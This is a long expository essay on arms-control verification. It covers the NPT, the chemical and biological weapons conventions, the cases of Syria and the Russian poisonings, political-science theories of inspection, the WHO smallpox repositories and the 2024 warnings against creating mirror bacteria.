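India has refused to sign the NPT since 1968 on the grounds that it divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The charge is accurate, since five countries may keep weapons that the treaty forbids to everyone else, inspectors see only what the five choose to show them, and Article VI has never forced the five to destroy a warhead. American and Russian arsenals shrank greatly after the 1980s, but through treaties the two countries negotiated for their own reasons. The nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025.

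The main defense of the NPT is that without it the world might have many more nuclear powers. During the treaty's negotiation, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear powers within 20 years, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Six countries had the bomb by the end of the 1960s, counting Israel, which has never admitted having it. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built bombs since then, though South Africa has given its up. Of these four, only North Korea built its bomb after joining the treaty.

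This record does not prove that the treaty was responsible. A government that does not want a bomb loses little by signing, so the states that joined were already less likely to build one. Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s and 1980s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry by setting up a joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT.

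Even so, the treaty probably slowed the spread. The United States could press Taiwan more easily because Taiwan had accepted a rule and inspectors could check whether it complied. Members also benefit even if the five nuclear-weapon states don't disarm. Egypt may resent the American arsenal, but it is better off if Saudi Arabia and Libya have no bombs and inspectors can confirm it. That is a good reason to accept an unequal treaty, as long as members believe that complying makes them safer.

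The treatment of Iran weakens that belief. In 2025, two nuclear-armed countries, one of which never joined the NPT, bombed Iranian plants that were under safeguards, while North Korea left the treaty, built its weapons and has not been attacked. Iran was not a model member, and it had enriched uranium far beyond what its power stations needed, but a government that feels threatened may still conclude that North Korea made the better choice. It would have to act quickly, though, because Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and any country with a large enrichment program now has to expect that its enemies would attack during those months.

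## Chemical and biological weapons, with inspectors and without

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their weapons to every member, great powers included, so India's objection to the NPT does not apply to them. Both let countries keep large peaceful industries that could make the forbidden weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

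### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine, which would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb.

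Inspectors can't see what an owner intends, so the convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for each.

| Schedule | What it lists | What members may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons | Hold up to one metric ton in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Make and use them in declared plants, and trade them only with other members |
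| 3 | Risky chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Make and sell them, with declarations and occasional inspections |

Each year members declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, along with many plants that make other organic chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to some of them to check that the declarations are accurate and that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The 2027 budget pays for 241 industry inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties of the OPCW*, which Britain delivered in November 2026. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit the average plant about once in twenty years, though they visit the riskiest more often.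 Routine inspections mainly stop a government from using its declared industry as cover for making chemical weapons.

The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member may request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The accused country may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access," for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors into a random selection of rooms. It can also wait about five days after the first notice before letting inspectors in.

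The United States originally wanted stricter inspections, and its 1984 draft called for them at very short notice. Many officials expected the Soviet Union to reject this. When the Soviet government accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, and by 1991 they were arguing for managed access.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and a guilty country could use the five days to clean up. The accused might also retaliate with a request of its own.

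### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction at specially built plants. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared weapons in the world on 7 July 2023.

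Russia and the United States gave up their last declared chemical weapons without the certainty that Craig thinks states demand before giving up their last nuclear ones. They could tolerate the risk of being wrong because a country that secretly kept a few hundred tons of nerve agent could kill many people but could not dominate a rival that still had nuclear weapons. Armies can also partly protect their soldiers against gas. Chemical disarmament is therefore an encouraging precedent for careful verification, but a weak one for nuclear abolition.

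### What Syria hid

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

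Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW at the time, has said that a challenge inspection would have been the normal response, but no member would request one. He had no authority to start one himself, so in the spring of 2014 he created a fact-finding mission instead (Uzumcu, 2024). The mission could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it.

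In 2015 a joint team of the United Nations and the OPCW began investigating who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia ended the team's work two years later by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Russia could not block the decision because no country has a veto in the OPCW's conference. By January 2026 the new investigators had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. They attributed attacks to government forces and to the Islamic State.

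The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, including its vote. The convention's strongest remedy is to refer a serious breach to the Security Council, where Russia could veto action against Syria, its ally.

The OPCW had also known for years that Syria's declaration contained gaps and contradictions, but inspectors could not tell from these where to look. Most of the recent progress has come since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026, with the new government's help, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage sites and munitions, and regained its rights on 9 July, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

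In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, and 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about Syria's declaration are still open. In early November a team found more equipment that was probably part of the program.

The 2013 agreement still did a great deal of good by removing 1,300 tons of chemicals from a civil war. But as in South Africa's nuclear case, inspectors could reconstruct a secret program once the government wanted them to succeed.

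### The poisonings attributed to Russia

Less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July 2018 after contact with the same substance. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a Novichok-type agent. He died in prison in 2024, and Britain now says another toxin very probably killed him. Russia denies responsibility for all of these attacks.

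The OPCW's laboratories confirmed what the poison was in both the Salisbury case and the 2020 attack on Navalny, but did not determine who was responsible. Britain and other governments reached their conclusions about Russia through their own police and intelligence services.

An assassin needs very little poison, so routine inspections of chemical plants were unlikely to find its source. Any member state could have requested a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory, but none did. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first expansion of the schedules. In 2021, 45 countries used a formal procedure to question Russia about Navalny's poisoning, and Russia responded by sending them questions.

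Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council by a single vote in 2023, and its latest attempt to return failed on 24 November 2026, when it received only 46 votes, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. It remains a party to the convention.

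Ukraine accuses Russian troops of using riot-control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield. Police may use these agents, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Ukraine and Britain want the OPCW to identify those responsible. This would strengthen the case for sanctions but would not oblige any government to impose them.

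### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons according to their purpose. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or equipment for delivering them as weapons. They may keep dangerous germs for research and make vaccines and other defenses. The convention has no schedules, quantity limits or inspectors.

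The United States could accept a ban without inspections because President Richard Nixon had already ended its biological weapons program in 1969. His advisers thought germs were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a biological attack. The risk of Soviet cheating therefore seemed tolerable, and a demand for inspections would probably have prevented any agreement.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Members also promise to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many never send them, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. A member can leave on three months' notice, and the chemical convention's withdrawal clause is nearly the same.

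### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments entrusted with its official copies. But it greatly expanded its own biological weapons program as the convention was coming into force. In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height, the program employed tens of thousands of people across Biopreparat, military institutes and other ministries.

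In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Other governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and ordered it to end.

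It is uncertain whether inspectors would have found the Soviet biological weapons program earlier. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for everything. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits. Russian experts then inspected American sites, including some belonging to a pharmaceutical company, and the arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia never opened its main military biological institutes. The visits had some value because they made it harder for Soviet officials to keep claiming the work was peaceful, but the visitors knew where to go largely because of a defector.

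### The protocol of 2001

Revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded many governments that the Biological Weapons Convention needed some form of verification. A group of government experts known as VEREX identified 21 possible measures in its *Report* (1993). The following year the convention's members set up another group to draft proposals for "a legally binding instrument" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023).

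By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants and received random visits. They could also have requested investigations of suspected cheating.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would expose trade secrets and the country's biodefense work. The talks stopped, and at a review conference that December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

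The two American objections were hard to meet together, because more thorough visits would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets. Both had some merit, since a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and a company's most valuable property may be a particular organism or process. But the United States also had secret biodefense projects, reported by The New York Times in September 2001, that other governments might easily have taken for weapons work.

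### The working group in 2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to strengthen it. The group's subjects included verification, which governments had not formally discussed under the convention for 20 years, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023). The group operates by consensus, so any country can block a decision. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

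This figure overstates how close the report is to completion. Countries need not stand by any paragraph unless they all accept the whole document, and at the August session some withdrew support from wording they had accepted in informal talks. The chairman had also set aside several of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in any new bodies. The United States questioned language on "legally-binding" verification. Export controls remain deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because some countries want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse sales.

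The draft would create one body to advise on new science, another to promote international cooperation, and a group to discuss verification. CBW Events reported in 2025 that many delegations had supported letting such a verification group meet for 20 working days a year. Even if every country accepts the draft, the convention will still have no inspectors.

The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and a review conference will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

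### Two features of a technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, have a theory of why states can agree to inspect some technologies and not others. They focus on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. Calling a technology dual use explains little, because almost every weapon is related to a technology with peaceful uses.

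The first feature, distinguishability, determines how much checking an agreement needs. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian equipment into weapons. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, so spies or satellites can count battleships. Checking a drone factory may require an inspector inside.

The second feature, integration, determines how much harm an inspector can do. A technology with few uses is usually isolated from other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, which is one reason governments accept nuclear safeguards. But if a technology is widely used, inspectors may learn about other weapons or valuable commercial products.

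| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | Poor prospects: modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and examined 29 episodes. They call the last combination in the table a "dead zone" because states have reached almost no arms control agreements there.

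Their best evidence comes from technologies whose features changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

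Satellites changed in the opposite direction. Early ones had a few specialized uses, but by the late 1970s armies and businesses had come to depend on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States said was civilian but struggled to prove.

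These comparisons are more convincing than the overall count because the same two governments negotiated each time. But political relations also changed between the talks, and satellites became better at watching missile sites. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge such influences and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's honesty may also find bombing targets, military weaknesses or people willing to join a coup. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why countries fail to agree, they argue, because a country can ease that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

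Their model has an inspecting country and an inspected country that might arm in secret. If one ignores a small discount on future benefits, the inspected country has no reason to cheat when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In each period, λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two countries' combined savings from the agreement, G is the cheater's gain from successful arming, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A successful effort also ends the agreement, because the new weapons become known.

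For example, if λ is 0.2, S is 15, G is 50 and k is 1, the right side is 9 and the left side is 3 + 12τ. Inspectors then need at least a 50 percent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Their security requirement sets a maximum, because beyond some level of openness the inspecting country learns so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If that happens only when inspections can detect 70 percent of efforts, a detection rate between 50 and 70 percent will work. If it happens at 40 percent, no inspection system can satisfy both countries. In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only cheating, however tempting it is to cheat.

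Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, governments agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were.

UN inspectors missed most of Iraq's biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its forbidden programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. It had none, but the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, so fear of spying was probably only part of his reason for obstructing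 inspectors.

### How well the two bans fit

The chemical convention fits Coe and Vaynman's theory fairly well. Most routine inspections take place at commercial plants with few military secrets, and managed access protects other sites. The theory also predicts that a government with secrets of its own would resist intrusive inspections, and the United States retreated from stricter challenge inspections and rejected the biological protocol in 2001. The only working paper submitted before the August 2026 session opened was an Iranian proposal to prohibit attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Iran's inspected nuclear plants had recently been bombed, so it had reason to worry about who would use an inspector's findings.

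Vaynman and Volpe's theory separates chemical from biological weapons less clearly. They observe that armies give both to small specialist units, while the related peaceful industries reach into much of the economy. By that description, the two should have similar prospects for restraint. Yet Vaynman and Volpe class chemical technology as having few uses, because of its narrow military role, and modern biotechnology as having many. They explain that chemical companies pressed for inspection rules that would protect trade secrets, but this shows that a widely used technology can still be inspected if the rules are careful enough.

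The weapons' scale probably explains more of the difference. A chemical arsenal large enough to matter in a war weighs hundreds or thousands of tons, and its owner needs factories and storage depots that inspectors can find. Germs reproduce, so a small collection in an ordinary laboratory can start a large program. Both chemical and biological weapons work are hard to distinguish from peaceful work, but biological work is much harder to distinguish, and a classification with only "high" and "low" hides that.

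If governments signed only agreements they could verify, the Biological Weapons Convention would not exist. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as an exception that supports their theory, because its lack of verification made it a flawed agreement. That is a reasonable judgment of how well the convention works, but their theory is also about whether states reach agreements, and nearly all states joined this one. Coe and Vaynman's model allows a ban without inspectors when the temptation to cheat is low. That fits how American officials saw germ weapons in 1972, but evidently not how Soviet leaders did.

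Neither theory explains much about Syria. Assad let inspectors in because he feared American bombing, not because inspection had become less risky for him. The theories also don't explain why challenge inspections go unused, because they are mainly about why governments refuse to be inspected. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has already agreed to accept these inspections, but for almost thirty years no government has been willing to request one.

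## Smallpox stocks and mirror bacteria

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the disease. WHO's *Smallpox* dates the last natural case to Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The variola virus, which causes smallpox, survived in laboratory freezers. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now hold all the live virus that any government has declared.

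Restricting smallpox stocks to two laboratories is an example of containment. The limit comes from WHO, which has no troops and cannot impose sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention does not set this limit, because it allows members to keep dangerous germs for peaceful research.

### From 76 laboratories to two

As smallpox disappeared from nature, laboratories became the most likely source of a new outbreak. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011) recounts several accidents. In 1973 a London laboratory worker caught the disease and survived, but two visitors to the hospital where she was staying caught it and died. In 1975 an infected chimpanzee escaped from a Munich laboratory and reportedly spent several days in a nearby park. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, became the last person known to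 have died of the disease.

In 1975 WHO began asking laboratories whether they held smallpox virus, and by late 1978 it had identified 76 that did. It asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few designated centers, and 65 had done so by November 1978. By 1983 only two collections remained, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Jonathan Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* explains that these two had served as reference laboratories for the eradication campaign and already had the largest collections.

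WHO could not check whether countries had given up their samples, so it relied on good faith. Most governments had little reason to cheat, because a smallpox collection was of little use to them and endangered their own citizens. That made giving it up even easier than agreeing not to put missiles on the seabed. The two superpowers did not have to give up anything.

In 1994 Russia moved its smallpox collection to VECTOR, a research center near Novosibirsk in Siberia, without asking WHO. The Moscow building had poor security, so the move may well have made the collection more secure. WHO imposed no penalty and came to treat VECTOR as the authorized site. By about 2009 VECTOR had 691 samples and the CDC had 451.

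### Who owns the virus

In 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked who legally owned the stocks. WHO staff wrote to the ten countries that had declared stocks in 1977, and seven replied. One said it still owned the samples it had sent away. Some had given up their rights, and others had sent samples without mentioning ownership. WHO's *Eradication de la variole* (2008) concluded that legal ownership was uncertain and varied by case.

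Hammond, who wrote for groups that want the virus destroyed, argues that the stocks are an international resource held in trust, and that the Assembly may withdraw its authorization at any time. He has a good case, since the two laboratories received other countries' samples only because the Assembly had asked for the transfers. But the Assembly cannot collect the samples if a host refuses, and Euratom's legal title to Europe's civilian nuclear material has the same weakness.

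### What WHO inspects and approves

Scientists may work with live variola virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories of the two repositories, and they need WHO's permission for each project. An advisory committee reviews the proposals. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the committee assessed ten continuing projects in 2018 and that WHO approved them all. Tucker notes that a project must directly benefit public health and that scientific interest alone is not enough.

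WHO also sends a team to inspect each repository, in principle every two years. The inspectors assess the laboratory's biological risk management, including equipment, staff training, emergency plans and security, but they cannot establish that nobody has ever taken a sample away. The accounting that inspectors use for uranium would not help, because scientists who work with live virus grow more of it. Someone could remove a little and leave the inventory looking complete.

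Inspections have sometimes fallen behind schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that nobody inspected VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, or Atlanta between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably explains much of this. The gap at VECTOR was still unfortunate, because a gas explosion damaged a building there in September 2019, though Russian officials said there was no dangerous material in that area. Russia admitted inspectors in 2023 and November 2025, while it was at war with Ukraine and on bad terms with most Western governments.

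The United States tested the arrangement in a different way by leaving WHO but keeping its smallpox virus. It completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). WHO inspectors still visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May. WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to follow up on its other findings.

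A country can therefore leave the organization that supervises its stocks, keep the stocks and still let the inspectors in. This is better than an end to inspections, but it depends entirely on American goodwill. Leaving also has drawbacks for the United States. CDC staff used to take part in inspections of the Russian collection, and members of the U.S. Senate complain in a letter that the country no longer has a say in decisions about either repository.

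WHO has separate rules for the virus's DNA. Other laboratories may hold pieces of it, for example to develop diagnostic tests, but no more than 20 percent of the genome. WHO forbids anyone to genetically engineer variola virus or to try to produce live virus from DNA. WHO cannot enforce these rules itself. They are recommendations that governments are supposed to write into their own laws or safety guidelines.

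### Why the virus still exists

WHO's experts and member states originally expected to destroy the last smallpox stocks within a few years. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes the first missed deadlines.

| Decision | Date for destruction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert committee, 1990 | 31 December 1993 | Scientists objected |
| Expert committee, 1994 | 30 June 1995 | WHO's executive board postponed the question |
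| Assembly, 1996 | 30 June 1999 | In May 1999 the Assembly allowed research until the end of 2002 |
| Assembly, 2002 | None | Research continued with no end date |
| Assembly, 2011 | None | The Assembly put off the discussion for three years |
| Assembly, 2024 | None | The next review is due by 2029 |

In 1998 WHO asked its 191 members whether they still supported destroying the virus. Only 79 replied; 74 said yes and one said no. The expert committee was less united when it met in January 1999. Five members wanted to destroy the virus that June, two wanted to destroy it eventually and review the matter in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

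The majority did not prevail, largely because the United States had changed its position. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, had defected in 1992 and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox virus as a weapon. He said VECTOR had been directly involved. American intelligence later found circumstantial evidence that other countries, possibly including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, might have hidden samples. The American government concluded that it needed better drugs and vaccines, and that developing them required live virus.

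India secured an amendment in 1999 that would have ended the research after 2002 unless the Assembly voted to extend it. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the resolution in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) extended the research without setting a new date. According to MyJoyOnline, Iran led the opposition in 2011 to a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, to put off setting a date until 2016. The Assembly agreed only to return to the subject in 2014.

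Support for keeping the virus has since grown, mainly because of mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus. It spread around the world from 2022, and WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) count 124,753 confirmed cases in 128 countries by the end of 2024. Doctors responded with vaccines and drugs first developed against smallpox. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research in May 2024, with another review planned for 2029 or sooner.

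Thailand disagreed, and repeated at a board meeting that January that the stocks should be destroyed (WHO, *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting*, 2024). It said that until then, developing countries should get the resulting vaccines and medicines cheaply, and the countries that wanted to keep the virus should cover the cost.

### Keep it or destroy it

The main argument for keeping the virus is that undeclared stocks may exist. If a hostile government has hidden some, destroying the collections in Atlanta and Koltsovo would not remove that danger and might slow the development of treatments. Some scientists also expect research on the virus to reveal things about human disease that they cannot yet foresee. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) also records a concern that destroying the stocks would set a precedent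 for deliberately destroying archived material.

Those who want to destroy the virus answer that the declared stocks are dangerous too. Accidents have killed people, and a scientist with access could smuggle out a vial. The FBI concluded in 2008 that a researcher at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory had sent the anthrax letters. Supporters of destruction also think a complete ban would carry more moral and legal weight, because if nobody could lawfully possess the virus, governments could treat any possession as a crime against humanity.

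The planners of 1946 made a similar argument about uranium mines. It has less force for smallpox, because possessing the virus anywhere outside the two repositories already breaks the rules. Destroying the stocks would extend the ban to only two more sites, but it would remove the awkward exception for the two countries that once had the largest biological weapons programs.

The argument for keeping live smallpox virus for research has weakened as the research has succeeded. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine wanted a safer vaccine, better diagnostic tests and at least two antiviral drugs that worked in different ways. By 2018 most of WHO's advisers saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies already approved. They were divided about diagnostic tests, but most still wanted the virus for work on antiviral drugs. The United States approved the antiviral tecovirimat in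 2018 and brincidofovir, which works differently, in 2021.

In November 2024 the advisers nevertheless recommended developing more drugs, because the virus that causes mpox had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment. But there will always be a case for one more drug, so a policy of destroying the smallpox virus once the research is finished may mean keeping it forever.

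Destruction would also be impossible to verify, because inspectors could watch the vials burn but could not know whether someone had copied their contents earlier. Tucker thinks convincing verification would require challenge inspections anywhere in the world, and doubts that any country under suspicion would accept them. Destroying the declared stocks would probably reduce the risk of accidents and theft slightly and slow work on treatments somewhat. Neither effect seems large compared with the risk from hidden samples.

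WHO has been most successful where governments had few military reasons to resist. It helped reduce the number of smallpox virus collections from 76 to two with little more than letters and resolutions. It could not get the last two destroyed, because the governments holding them had come to see the virus as a matter of national security.

### Forgotten vials and a synthetic relative

In June 2014 a box of vials turned up in a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, where it had been for about sixty years. Sixteen of the vials were labeled with the name of the smallpox virus or seemed likely to contain it. The CDC tested them and found live virus in six, including a strain that scientists had not seen before. Laboratory staff later destroyed all the specimens in front of WHO observers.

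The United States had lost track of these vials. It had answered WHO's survey in the 1970s and had no evident reason to hide them, since it was openly keeping hundreds of others. An honest government can therefore make a false declaration, and even one forgotten box of live virus matters. Other laboratories have also found and destroyed old samples. No one found the Maryland vials through the accounting system, but the rules made clear what to do once they appeared.

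In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had synthesized horsepox virus, a close relative of variola, as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. WHO's advisers had heard about the synthesis in 2016. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) says this was the first time any virus in this group had been synthesized from scratch, and argues that it brought the return of smallpox a step closer.

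This was a more serious problem for containment than the forgotten vials. Guarding every sample prevents a capability from spreading only if people need a sample to get it. That was true of smallpox in 1980 but no longer is. Custody still helps, because most people would find it easier to steal a vial than to make the virus, but WHO also has to control who makes the DNA. At the January 2024 board meeting, Russia asked for measures against the illegal use of published smallpox genomes. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, mostly voluntarily.

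Synthesis makes destroying the smallpox stocks less useful, since someone might recreate the virus. It also makes keeping them less necessary, since scientists who needed the virus in an emergency might be able to recreate it if WHO changed its rules to let them.

Nobody can count on much warning, because a secret laboratory making the virus would be hard to find and the first sign might be a patient with a rash. Symptoms usually appear one to two and a half weeks after infection. WHO therefore relies heavily on preparing a response. In 2019 it held 2.8 million doses of vaccine in Switzerland, and four countries had pledged 27 million more. Worldwide stocks totaled about 600 to 700 million doses. Vaccines and drugs reduce what an attacker could gain from a breakout, though they cannot prevent one.

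### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist, so scientists have a chance to restrain this technology before anyone has a sample to guard. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms of these molecules.

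Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. Some are promising as medicines because the body's enzymes, which fit molecules of the normal form, break them down slowly. For years a few researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, also hoped to build an entire mirror cell. The US National Science Foundation supported Adamala's work on the idea.

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. Adamala had already given up her own work toward creating a mirror cell.

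The main concern about mirror bacteria was that the immune system might fail to stop them. It recognizes many bacteria by the shape of molecules on their surface, and mirror molecules would have the wrong shape. To produce a strong antibody response, the body also usually has to cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to immune cells, but its enzymes would struggle to cut mirror proteins. An infection might therefore grow with little resistance, as ordinary infections can in people born with severe immune defects.

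Animals and plants depend on similar defenses, so they would be in danger too. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria in soil and water might be unable to attack mirror bacteria. An escaped strain could then spread widely, with no obvious way to remove it.

Mirror bacteria would be greatly handicapped because much of the food in nature would be in the wrong form for them. The technical report concluded that some could still grow, because there are enough nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. This is one of the less certain steps in the argument, since the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with mirror molecules and from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. A full test would require making the organism, which the scientists want to prevent.

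The 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort. It asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating one and funders to declare that they would not pay for it. It did not call for an end to work on mirror molecules for medicine.

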